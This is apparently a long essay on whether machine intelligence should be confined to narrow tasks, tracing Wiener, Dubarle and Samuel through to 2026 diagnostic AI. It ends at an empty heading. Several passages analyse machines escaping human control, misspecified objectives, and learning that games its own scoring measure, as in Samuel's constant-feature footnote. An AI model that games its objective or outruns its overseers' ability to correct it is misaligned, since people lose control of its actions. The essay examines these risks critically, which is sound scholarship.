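# Should machine intelligence be kept to narrow technical tasks? The debate over the proper scope of AI, 1948 to 2026

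## What it means to limit the scope of a machine

Since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, scientists, philosophers and legislators have disagreed about how much work people should hand over to machines. Some wanted to limit machines to calculation and engineering and keep them out of matters such as justice, medicine or war. Others would let a machine advise on anything, as long as a person makes the decision. A more recent proposal would allow machines built for any single job but ban any machine that can do nearly all of them. Opponents of all these limits argue that they do more harm than good.

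Medical diagnosis is a convenient case for distinguishing these positions. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* on a test of MAI-DxO, a program that works towards a diagnosis in steps. It runs several AI models that act as a panel of doctors, proposing diagnoses, choosing questions and tests, and checking one another. The researchers turned 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into puzzles in which the program or a doctor started from a short summary and had to ask for every further finding. Each visit and test added to a running bill.

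Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) put the program's accuracy at more than twice that of general physicians. 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), a Korean report, gives fuller figures of 83% for the program, 22% for doctors without reference works and 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and the internet. On data from American emergency departments, the program scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The doctors were generalists, though, and the study left out the specialists to whom a hospital would normally pass cases as hard as the journal's. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) adds that the researchers used simulations rather than real patients.

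### Three kinds of limit

A legislature could restrict such a program in several ways. It could set a domain limit, which bars machines from a given kind of work, and forbid them to diagnose at all. It could set an authority limit, under which a machine may advise but a person must decide, and let the program propose a diagnosis but require a doctor to make it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener took roughly this position on diagnosis in *God and Golem, Inc.* in 1964. Or it could set a generality limit, which would not regulate medicine specifically but would forbid anyone to build a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work.

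The generality limit might affect MAI-DxO more than the other limits would, although it sounds the least related to hospitals. The program is an arrangement of other companies' general-purpose models, and it did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), the study's own data show that much of the gain came from those underlying models, and Microsoft's arrangement added to it. A law strict enough to cover such models would also remove MAI-DxO, even if nobody had objected to it as a diagnostic program. A domain limit on medicine would stop MAI-DxO but leave the models available for everything else.

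Authority varies independently of both. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that administers treatment through connected devices. The two could run the same software. To keep such differences in view, they grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on separate scales. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter: a simulation counts least, the physical world counts most, and a system that reaches the world only through people falls in between. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. (A fourth scale, for the complexity of goals, matters less here.)

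| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, which only replies in text | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as a web browser | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These grades are judgements rather than measurements. The car can do far fewer things than ChatGPT-3.5, but it acts by itself on public roads, where nobody can undo a mistake. The two language models are equally general, but the one with tools scores higher on autonomy and efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that the same model may have a very different profile depending on where its operators deploy it and what they connect it to. Anyone who wants to limit a machine's authority therefore has to consider the deployment as well as the model.

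The difference between generality and authority is clearest at the extremes. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) suspected that automata that could not learn already had a part in "push-button war". A device that fires a weapon when a signal crosses a threshold can be as simple as a thermostat. It would pass any limit on generality, yet it has the authority to kill. By contrast, a system competent in dozens of fields may only answer questions. People now often call such a system tool AI, as opposed to an agent, which carries out a series of actions towards a goal.

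### Narrow and general-purpose systems

A narrow system does the one kind of task its makers had in mind. AlphaGo, for example, only plays Go. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, including some its makers never planned for. ChatGPT-3.5, for example, could translate, give advice and write code.

A system's breadth is separate from its skill. "Levels of AGI", a scheme from Google DeepMind, grades progress toward AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning a system about as able as people across most intellectual work). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) summarizes the scheme as grading performance from emerging through competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman, applying every grade to both narrow and general systems, and treating autonomy as a further axis. Under the scheme, AlphaGo is a virtuoso narrow system, while the leading chatbots of 2024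 were only emerging general systems. A rule against general systems would therefore have covered those chatbots but not AlphaGo, despite AlphaGo's higher performance grade.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to a plain division into narrow and general. Their scale runs from a single game to a family of related tasks, several unlike fields, the majority of human cognitive fields, and all of them. A limit on generality would presumably apply at the step from "several" to "the majority", which would require a rule for counting fields. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows how much a system's rating depends on the method used. The DeepMind scheme rates a system by its minimum performance across tasks, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the number and variety of tasks it has mastered. A system with wide but uneven abilities could therefore exceed a limit based on the second measure while staying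 well below one based on the first.

### Objectives and learning machines

An objective is the measure of success that a machine maximises. For a program that runs a bottle factory, it might be the number of bottles made. A learning machine changes how it chooses actions based on past results, as a draughts program does when it revises its estimate of a piece's value after losing several games.

The difference between a machine that learns and one that does not is easiest to see in a simple game-playing program of the kind Wiener described. The program gives every legal move *m* a score:

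score(*m*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*m*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*m*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*m*)

Each *f* measures a feature of the move, such as pieces gained or freedom to move afterwards, and each *w* is that feature's weight. The program plays the move with the highest score. If the weights stay fixed, so does its style of play, and an opponent who finds a winning trick can keep using it. A learning program stops from time to time, reviews the record of earlier games, and looks for the weights that best fit the games it won rather than those it lost. It then uses those weights in later play.

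The programmer still chooses the features and the objective, which is to win, but the weights are now learned, and the programmer may be unable to foresee them. This can make a limit on the machine's scope harder to enforce, because its behavior is harder to predict. The choice of objective also matters more, because learning improves performance by that measure and takes no account of anything the measure leaves out.

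### Why the computer made the question unavoidable

The construction of earlier machines limited what they could do. In 1937 the British mathematician Alan Turing worked with telephone relays on a small machine for one cryptological job. It could do nothing else, so no law was needed to limit its use. By then he had already described, on paper, a machine that was not restricted in this way by its construction.

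The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains how a single machine can compute anything that any of Turing's imaginary machines of 1936 can. Each of these machines reads and writes symbols on a tape, and a finite table determines what it does next. The table can itself be written as a string of symbols, so one machine can read another's table. A universal machine can read any other machine's table and do what that machine would have done. Turing's friend David Champernowne thought that such a machine would need the Albert Hall to house it. Electronics removed that difficulty, and from 1945 Turing was planning a stored-program computer, which holds its instructions in the same memory as its data.

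*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gives the example of an instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. It might take the form 6809430217, where the last two digits stand for the operation. The hardware handles this like any other packet of ten digits, and nothing in it shows whether it belongs to a payroll, a bombing table or a diagnosis. Turing concluded that, speed aside, "it is unnecessary to design various new machines to do various computing processes", because one computer with enough storage could do them all, given a suitable program for each.

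A universal computer is not yet a general-purpose system in the sense used above, because it does only what somebody has managed to program, and in 1950 nobody could have written a program to match a physician. There are also problems that no program can solve. Turing had proved in 1936 that no mechanical method can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. But that limit divides some mathematical problems from others, and nothing in the theory or the hardware separates engineering from judging, healing or governing. People who wanted a boundary there would have to create it through law, professional custom or a decision not to write certain programs.

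### The grounds for limits

People have defended such boundaries on four grounds, and Wiener offered some version of each.

The simplest argument for limiting a machine's scope is that it cannot do the work. Wiener thought the brain's chief advantage was that it could handle vague ideas, such as the material of a poem or novel, which a computer would have to reject as formless. He specified that he meant the computers of his own day. This argument holds only while machines lack the ability, and regulators have begun to treat that as something to test. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration was considering whether some medical devices built on generative AI should have to demonstrate competence in their intended clinical tasks. If a machine passes a sound test of this kind, the objection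 no longer applies to it, at least for that task.

Good performance does not refute the claim that a machine is morally unfit to make a decision. On this view, somebody must be able to answer for what happens to a patient or a prisoner, and a machine cannot. Wiener thought people who dread a terrible decision are tempted to place responsibility for it on chance, on their superiors, or on a device they do not fully understand but take to be objective. He compared this with handing out blank cartridges among a firing squad.

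The same temptation can make an authority limit ineffective. A doctor who signs every suggestion the machine makes is still responsible for the decisions but no longer makes them. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that American provider groups have lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That may well be fair to doctors, but it would weaken one of the usual reasons for insisting that the doctor decide.

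A third worry is control. A machine may pursue its objective in a way that harms its owner. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity does what it was programmed to do, and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped months earlier. A machine may also act too fast, since a person who understands what is going wrong only after it has finished cannot prevent it. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric feedback unless it had a handle he could use to take over. The handle is a simple authority limit, and it helps only if the passenger sees the danger in time. Where nobody could react fast enough, or where a system is too capable for its operators to follow, the worry about control leads to stricter rules, including limits on generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not propose a ban on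 general systems, but they hold that full autonomy is undesirable unless a system's reach is contained, its aims are reliably the right ones and its capabilities are significantly limited.

The last ground for limiting scope is the power that machines give their owners. Wiener described a type of master who picks meek subordinates and is delighted to find that a machine can replace them, because it is efficient, never talks back, and never questions a dubious order, even with a glance. Clerks and soldiers sometimes refuse orders, but an owner who no longer needs them doesn't have to worry about refusal, and every improvement in the machine makes the owner more powerful. Someone persuaded by this argument might want a domain limit on war or government even if the machines were accurate and entirely obedient.

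### The case against limits

Opponents of limits start from the benefits that limits would give up. If the emergency-department figures for MAI-DxO held on real wards, a rule that left diagnosis to unaided doctors would mean roughly 33 fewer correct diagnoses in every 100 cases. Microsoft also estimates that the program's diagnostic costs were a half to a third of the usual amount. Authority limits give up less than outright bans, but they take up a qualified person's time at each decision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that greater autonomy saves human labour but reduces oversight.

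The opponents' other point is that the people who would decide instead are fallible too. Turing made this point in a 1947 talk that asked for "fair play" for machines. He observed that mathematicians blunder when they try out new techniques, and that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". By 1950 he hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. His standard seems right for judging the claim that machines cannot do the work, since a diagnostic program should be compared with the doctor the patient would actually have seen. It does much less to answer the worry about responsibility, and almost nothing to answer the worry about power, because neither depends on the machine making more mistakes than a person.

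The Microsoft figures do not test the authority limit, even on accuracy. Microsoft compared the program with doctors working without it, but under an authority limit doctors would work with it. They might catch the program's errors, or overrule it when it was right. Microsoft has since begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

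## Cybernetics and the idea of a governing machine, 1948 to 1954

The idea of a computer that governs a country grew out of wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. In September 1940, at the height of the German air raids on Britain, Norbert Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to offer his services. Wiener spent the next few years on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be a few moments later (Najafi and Galison, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, 2003).

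### The anti-aircraft predictor

Gunners had to predict an aircraft's position because aircraft had become so fast that a shell aimed directly at one would arrive after it had gone. The pilot could dodge, but Wiener argued in *Cybernetics* (1948) that the pilot's choices were limited. Too sharp a turn would make him lose consciousness or break up the plane, the controls took time to act, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training. The plane's recent path therefore gave some information about where it would be next.

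Suppose the shell takes 20 seconds to arrive, and let *x*(*t*) be the aircraft's position along one axis at time *t*. A simple method draws a straight line through the present position and the position ten seconds ago, and extends it:

forecast = *x*(*t*) + 2[*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − 10)] = 3*x*(*t*) − 2*x*(*t* − 10)

Wiener used the position at every second of the last ten, each with its own weight:

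forecast = *w*₀*x*(*t*) + *w*₁*x*(*t* − 1) + … + *w*₁₀*x*(*t* − 10)

He used the statistics of a recorded flight to choose the weights that minimized the average squared distance between forecast and true position.

Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, reported a trial on two test flights. He took the weights from the first flight and counted a hit whenever the forecast fell within 40 yards of the aircraft. His method scored 43 hits on the first flight, against 41 for straight-line prediction, and 48 against 53 on the second flight with the same weights. In a further trial in January 1943, which used data from both flights, his method scored 72 hits in all and straight-line prediction scored 77.

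Wiener thought the main cause was the shell's 20 seconds in the air, which gave the aircraft a good chance to change course. He concluded that existing equipment was already closer than he had expected to the best that "any imaginable apparatus" could achieve. Two flights are little evidence for such a broad conclusion, and Wiener himself wanted data from dozens or hundreds more before anyone tried to build his device. His sponsors did not renew the contract. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America in the Second World War and after*, they judged the work not practical enough.

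### Feedback

The gun also had to turn to the position it was given. In cold weather the grease stiffened and the gun turned too slowly. Engineers measured how far the gun lagged behind its proper position and used the difference to give it an extra push. This is feedback, the control of a machine based on its actual performance rather than its expected performance.

The size of the correction affects whether the gun settles on its target. In a simplified version, the gun is off target by an error *e*, and at each step the mechanism corrects it by *k* times that error, leaving an error of (1 − *k*)*e*. With *k* = 0.5, the error halves each time. With *k* = 1.5, the gun overshoots, but each swing is half the size of the last, so it settles. With *k* = 2.5, each swing is one and a half times the size of the last, so the gun never settles. Delay between error and correction can have the same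 effect. Within safe limits, though, feedback has a great advantage over forecasting because it works without any information about why the gun is slow.

Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow came to believe that people work in a similar way. A man who picks up a pencil does not know which muscles he is using; he reduces the remaining distance until his hand reaches it. The gunner and the enemy pilot were parts of the system, so the mathematics had to account for their habits as well as the properties of the gun. Wiener called the general study of control and communication in animals and machines "cybernetics", after the Greek for "steersman". He did not know that the physicist Ampère had used the word in 1834 for the science of government.

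### Dubarle's article

*Cybernetics* came out in Paris and the United States on 22 October 1948. On 28 December, Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian with a strong interest in logic, reviewed it in *Le Monde* under the headline "Vers la machine à gouverner" ("Towards the governing machine"). The French group Pièces et main d'œuvre, which is hostile to digital technology, reprinted the full review in its 2021 pamphlet *Règne machinal*.

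Dubarle started with the big American calculators. They could compute a shell's path in 30 seconds, less time than the shell took to fly it, where a skilled person needed at least two days. He thought them probably more important than the atomic bomb. They were also, in his view, only one species of a larger group, and he listed five other families, some already at work and some barely begun:

- machines that replace a missing sense, such as a device to let blind people hear a printed page
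- machines that sort information, such as an automatic bibliography covering all the world's libraries
- machines that predict, such as those that direct anti-aircraft fire
- machines that run a service, such as a postal cheque office or, some day, a bank
- machines that play games, such as a chess player that never misses a mate in three moves

All of them gather data on a set problem and turn it into a result, which may be knowledge or a decision.

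Dubarle then wrote that economic life and public opinion seem to show some statistical regularity, even if individual buyers and voters do not. He imagined a machine that would collect figures on production and markets. It would use these, along with people's average psychology and the measures a government could take, to predict the most probable course of events. Its predictions could only be probabilistic, but so were predictions of an aircraft's flight, which gunners already made by machine.

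A forecast alone does not determine which policy to choose, so Dubarle turned to game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had set it out in a 1944 book. Dubarle treated government as a game with many players, a great deal of data and incomplete rules. He concluded from the chess machine that a machine could find the most favourable decision, at least within limits. A state with such a machine would be the shrewdest player in every field and the only one coordinating all the separate decisions. It could force any other player to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, without using violence, merely by playing the game.

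Dubarle gave no worked example, but suppose a manufacturer earns 5 by following the plan and would earn 8 by ignoring it if the state did nothing. A state that foresees the disobedience can redirect fuel, credit or orders beforehand, so that ignoring the plan brings a loss of 10. The manufacturer then chooses to follow the plan. This works only if the state controls something the manufacturer cannot do without, a premise Dubarle left unstated, and information alone does not give the state that control.

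Dubarle did not expect any of this soon. The volume of information was one obstacle, but a worse one was that the rules of human affairs change during the game, partly because the players react to each result. His example was the recent American election, which Harry Truman won although the Gallup poll had forecast his defeat. Dubarle thought such forecasts could be stable under only two conditions. Either most players would be unaware enough for informed players to exploit them, and perhaps to keep them unaware, or most would willingly defer to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. In both cases the forecasts would hold because most people had stopped acting on their own judgment. Dubarle feared a political Leviathan that would make Hobbes's look like a pleasant joke. He recommended that the teams creating cybernetics add a few serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

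### The French reception

Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, credits Dubarle with seeing very early that the new machines would process information and not just calculate. But Triclot thinks Dubarle missed the concept underlying this, Turing's universal machine. Dubarle came closest in a parenthetical remark about machines that alter their own wiring as the program directs. Otherwise he described separate devices, some digital and some analogue.

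Triclot traces the list to two sources. The reading device, the predictor and the chess player came from Wiener's book. The sorting and administrative machines came from a February 1948 article by Louis Couffignal, who ran the mechanical computing laboratory of France's national research body. Couffignal had toured the American projects and decided that their approach was wrong. He modelled his own machine on an office full of human calculators. It would carry out several stages of the work at once and record intermediate results on tape in the order later stages needed them, so it would not need a large electronic memory. It had no stored program and could not choose its next instruction based on a result. The project failed and ended in 1952. Triclot sees the governing machine as this mechanised office enlarged to the scale of the world.

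That seems right about the picture but less so about the argument. Dubarle's reasoning relies on two devices, the predictor and the chess player, that both came from Wiener, and the choice between ruin and cooperation depends on what the state knows and controls, however its computers are designed. The missing idea matters more for preventing such a state. A law could forbid building a special governing machine, but on a universal machine it would be one more program, perhaps running on the same computers that clear the postal cheques.

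Dubarle soon drew back. In September 1950 the magazine *Esprit* published an issue on cybernetics, which its new editor, Albert Béguin, opened by attacking technocrats and the "inhuman city" they were preparing. In a much calmer contribution, Dubarle wrote that books and articles had led people to expect a rational government of society at last, but that the means for it had hardly begun to exist and there was time to think about it. Triclot reads this as a deliberate attempt to deflate the earlier promises. Dubarle had changed his emphasis more than his position, since he had already said in 1948 that the machine was not for the near future. By the early 1960s he was attending a Paris seminar on the mathematics of political and strategic problems.

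The alarm continued after he had lost interest in it. Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, notes that Raoul Vaneigem denounced plans for a "cybernetised state" in 1967. In 1980 *Le Monde* returned to governing machines with an article by Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the French school for senior civil servants. He wrote that France had 120,000 automated files and that the average French person appeared in about 200. Clumsy administration had often let people escape the rules, he wrote, and computers were making that harder. His worry did not depend on game theory or accurate forecasts, only on officials being able to keep records and connect them.

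### Wiener's answer

Wiener (1950) quoted Dubarle at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which he revised in 1954. Dubarle had written of measures that a government could take, but the English version refers to quantities that somebody could measure, which makes the machine sound like an observer of society rather than an instrument for comparing policies. The English version also loses an allusion to Huxley by translating *le meilleur des mondes*, the French title of *Brave New World*, as "the best of worlds".

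Wiener thought the danger of a governing machine was that a person or a group might use it to increase their control over everyone else. He did not find the machine frightening in itself, because it was far too crude to show a thousandth part of the independent, purposive behaviour of a human being. He also warned that leaders might control people without such machines, through political techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibilities as if they had been designed mechanically.

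Wiener thought this had already started. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had suggested that a chess program might be a first step towards a machine for judging military situations, and Wiener warned his readers to take the suggestion seriously. He wrote that agencies on both sides of the Cold War were applying game theory to conflict, and he believed that the Russians had also taken into account the players' fatigue and other psychological limits. He concluded that a "sort of *machine à gouverner*" was already in operation on both sides, in the form of a technique followed by a machine-like group of men. This stretches Dubarle's idea a long way, and Wiener supported his claim about the Russians with only a general reference to Soviet conduct. But his argument does separate the method from the hardware, since a ministry could treat people as pieces in a game using only pencil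 and paper.

Wiener thought the machine could not yet dominate people because it could not take the variety of human behaviour into account. It could rule only a society in which the differences between individuals had almost disappeared. He also agreed with Dubarle that the anthropologist and the philosopher were needed. He complained that Americans prized "know-how" and neglected "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He told of an engineer who bought an expensive player piano and was interested in its mechanism rather than the music.

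Wiener did not propose a ban. In *Cybernetics* he had written that scientists could not suppress the new techniques, and that trying to would leave their development to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. He recommended helping the public understand them, and advised his colleagues to keep their own work to fields remote from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology. This advice would limit the scope of research only for scientists who chose to follow it.

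### Why societies are hard to calculate

Even before Dubarle wrote, Wiener had doubted that anyone could calculate how a society would behave. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead had urged him to apply cybernetics to social problems, but he explained in 1948 that he expected little from it because social statistics come in short runs. He wrote that it was of little use to combine steel industry figures from before and after the introduction of the Bessemer process.

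The usual formula for the error of an average is σ/√*n*, where σ is the spread of the single measurements and *n* is their number. By this formula, a hundred years of annual figures should give an average about three times as accurate as ten years of them, but only if all hundred figures measure the same thing. If the industry changes fundamentally every ten years, ninety of them describe something that no longer exists. Wiener's predictor had a small version of this problem when the weights from one flight predicted the next less accurately than a straight line did.

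In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener returned to the argument to explain why he had kept cybernetics out of economics. He noted that the meaning of steel production figures changes with every invention that affects steel or its competitors, and that the first skyscraper built of aluminium would alter all later demand for steel. He called economics a game whose rules change in important ways every ten years or so, and compared it to the Queen's croquet in *Alice in Wonderland*. He thought economists were copying the physics of 1850, building elaborate theories of supply and demand with little attention to how anyone measured these quantities. He called precise formulas for such vague quantities "a sham and a waste of time". He did not rule out social uses of cybernetics, but he wanted engineers and biologists to test the ideas first. Others were less patient, and *Norbert Wiener and the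 Social Sciences* (Geyer and van der Zouwen, 1994) discusses the sociologists and political scientists he inspired.

Two further objections in *Cybernetics* apply to Dubarle's governing machine. First, social scientists disturb what they study, so investigating the stock market may upset it. Second, Wiener wrote that in game theory, having many players usually leads to extreme instability. Suppose three people divide 100 by majority vote. If A and B agree to take 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A can then offer C 50, and the bargaining never settles, because under any division some pair could gain by making a new deal. A state that tried to impose its plan might likewise face shifting coalitions, some of them among its own officials.

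Wiener then weakened this objection himself. Game theory assumes that all the players are perfectly intelligent, and he thought that many were not. He wrote that a fool is about as predictable as a rat in a maze, and that people who wanted to exploit fools were already using straw votes, opinion samples and radio ratings. Such exploitation is close to the first of Dubarle's two conditions for a stable forecast. Wiener took comfort that nobody is entirely a fool and that the manipulators had not yet perfected their methods.

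### What better computers would change

Several of these objections were about the equipment of the time. The computers Wiener knew could examine every possibility in chess only about two moves ahead, and Dubarle's worry about the volume of information was also about storage and speed. Wiener's remark about the machine's crudeness, which he called "the weakness that saves us so far", also concerned existing equipment, since he gave no reason why later machines should be as crude.

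The argument from short runs depends partly on poor data. A government that receives sales figures daily has thousands of observations before the rules change, while one that receives them annually has ten. But better data collection does not increase the number of wars, elections or financial crises per decade, so a machine forecasting them will still have few comparable cases to learn from.

The wartime trials also suggest that society's unpredictability is less of an obstacle to a governing machine than Wiener made it sound. If he was right about the cause of his misses, a faster computer would not have helped, because the pilot had not yet made the turn that the machine needed to foresee, but a shorter wait would have. Wiener expected his method to show its advantage at flight times well below 20 seconds. A government can also shorten the wait by watching the latest figures and correcting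 its course often instead of planning years ahead, much as the gun's mechanism corrects itself without measuring the grease. Chile's Cybersyn project tried something similar in the early 1970s. Policies that take a year to work, however, still leave plenty of room for overshooting.

More computing power does not by itself solve the problem that people react. Analysts can build expected reactions into a model, but people who learn of the resulting forecast may react to it in turn. A state could keep its forecasts secret, but it would then depend again on Dubarle's condition that most players remain unaware. Its success would depend more on the press, the courts and the opposition than on the computer. The choice between ruin and cooperation also depends on the gap between the state and everyone else. If firms, unions and citizens have similar machines and data, better computers need not widen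 that gap.

Wiener's main fear depends least on how well the machine works. A group that wants to control other people does not need to predict an economy. It can use records like those Kalfon described to find opponents and refuse them a job or a permit. Even an inaccurate system can do this if people cannot challenge its results.

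## Wiener, Samuel and the division of work between people and machines, 1959 to 1964

When Wiener wrote about the governing machine in 1950, he feared that some people would use machines to control others. By the end of the decade he also thought that a machine could ruin the people using it, even if nobody meant any harm. Much of his evidence came from a program that played checkers. Its author, the IBM computer scientist Arthur Samuel, thought Wiener had misunderstood what such programs were.

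### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel had a computer playing checkers in 1952, added a learning procedure in 1955 and showed the result on television in February 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) explained that he chose a game because its rules and goal are definite, while many economically important problems lack definite rules. Checkers was also far too big to search completely, since a full search would cover about 10⁴⁰ choices of move and take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second.

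The program therefore looked only a short way ahead, usually three moves, or more when pieces were about to be captured. It scored the position at the end of each line of play. Then it worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine, and made the move that led to the best score.

The score was a weighted sum of features, like the one described earlier for a simple game-playing program. Samuel fixed the weight of one feature, the advantage in pieces, because it defined the task. He supplied 38 others, and the program used 16 of them at a time. He did not specify how much each one mattered, or even whether it was good or bad to have.

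Suppose that only two features count, mobility (freedom to move) and control of the centre. With invented numbers, the program might face this choice:

| Move | Mobility | Centre | Score with weights 4 and 2 | Score with weights 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 18 | 12 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |

The program makes move A when it gives mobility a weight of 4 and the centre a weight of 2. If learning reverses the weights, the program makes move B in the same position.

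Wiener described a program that revises its weights after reviewing whole games, but Samuel's did so during play. At each turn it saved the score it had given to the position. At the next turn it compared that score with a new one, found by looking ahead from the position actually reached. Suppose mobility has a weight of 4 and the centre a weight of 2. If the earlier position had a mobility of 3 and a centre of −1, it scored 4 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 10. If the later look-ahead gives only 4, the difference, which Samuel called delta, is −6. The first score was too high, so mobility, which raised it, probably has too much weight, and the centre, which lowered it, too little. A single difference has little effect, because the program keeps a running record of how often each feature's sign agrees with delta's. Many differences like this one could lower mobility's weight to 2 and raise the centre's to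 4.

The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed three times, the program cut Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case it had settled on a mediocre style that small changes could not improve. In the first test of 28 games, it played extremely poorly for the first seven, but by the last seven people called it a better-than-average player. Its learning was erratic, though. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and after 28 games the program still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

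Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to beat its programmer at checkers. Wiener gave the figure as 10 to 20 hours. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener added that Samuel had been no expert at the game and had started winning again after some instruction and practice. Samuel's winning may not have lasted, since Burck (1964) reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that the program now consistently beat him.

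Wiener thought that a little more work on the endgame might bring Samuel's checkers program close to master level, but this was too optimistic. In 1967 Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described a much better version that still could not outplay the masters. In his draft epilogue to the project, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he admitted that even players below master level had found ways to lead it into positions where it played very badly. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program left the false impression that checkers was a solved game, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

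### Wiener's argument of 1960

Wiener's May 1960 article in *Science* came from a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. He began by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People inferred from this belief, he wrote, that a machine made by human beings must always remain open to human interference. He thought that this inference did not hold for machines that learn.

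A designer who sets a program's weights can explain its moves by pointing to those weights. If the program sets its own weights, the designer no longer effectively understands many of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions. Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to explain any machine, but they might need longer to do so than the machine needed to finish its task.

Speed therefore matters even if the machine is no cleverer than its owner. Wiener treated human control as a case of feedback, in which the operator has to see what is going wrong to correct it. He compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no sensation of where his limbs are. An off switch is likewise useless to someone who does not know when to press it.

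If nobody can intervene in time, the machine will carry out its objective in full, including any mistake in it. In the bottle factory, maximizing output also maximizes profit as long as customers buy all the bottles, so the results look excellent. Once sales stop rising, making more bottles no longer increases profit, but the machine continues as before. Wiener concluded that people who start a process they cannot interrupt must be quite sure that they have given the machine the purpose they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

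The factory example illustrates a bad objective well, but it doesn't show the danger of speed, because the owner has six months to check the warehouse. Wiener's other example, a machine that decides when to start a nuclear war, fits the whole argument better. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, using scoring rules that somebody chose. If the rules gave one point for each enemy base destroyed and subtracted nothing for cities lost at home, a strategy that destroyed 100 bases and lost every city would score 100, while one that ended the crisis without a shot would score 0. A machine trained on this game would learn to prefer the first strategy and could carry it out within minutes.

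Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves does not fit the rest of the article. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He imagined that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman master, and said that the rule of machines foretold by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler was coming nearer as machines improved. But the bottle factory is dangerous because it is completely obedient. A slave has purposes of his own, and nothing Wiener said about learning, speed or objectives shows that a machine would acquire any.

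### How far the checkers program supported him

The checkers program gave only partial support to the claim that learning hides a machine's reasons. Samuel had the computer print the 12 leading features and their standing at frequent intervals, and he could restore an earlier state by hand. But he could not follow the calculation behind each move. The program took about 30 seconds per move and 7.5 milliseconds to score a position, so it had time to score up to 4,000 positions, which would have taken days to check by hand. Still, Wiener went too far when he wrote that such machines "most definitely escape" from their maker's completely effective control, because Samuel could stop his program whenever he liked, even though he had lost some games to it.

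Samuel's paper contains better evidence for the danger of a badly stated objective than Wiener's article does. Samuel wrote that if the programmer reversed the sign of the term for pieces, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away. In a footnote he pointed out a subtler problem with the learning procedure, which rewarded agreement between the present score and the later one. A program could get perfect agreement by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, and learn nothing about checkers. Samuel prevented this by forcing the program to count pieces. He could do so because he knew what a sensible result would look like and could run the program again if he didn't get one.

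### Samuel's refutation

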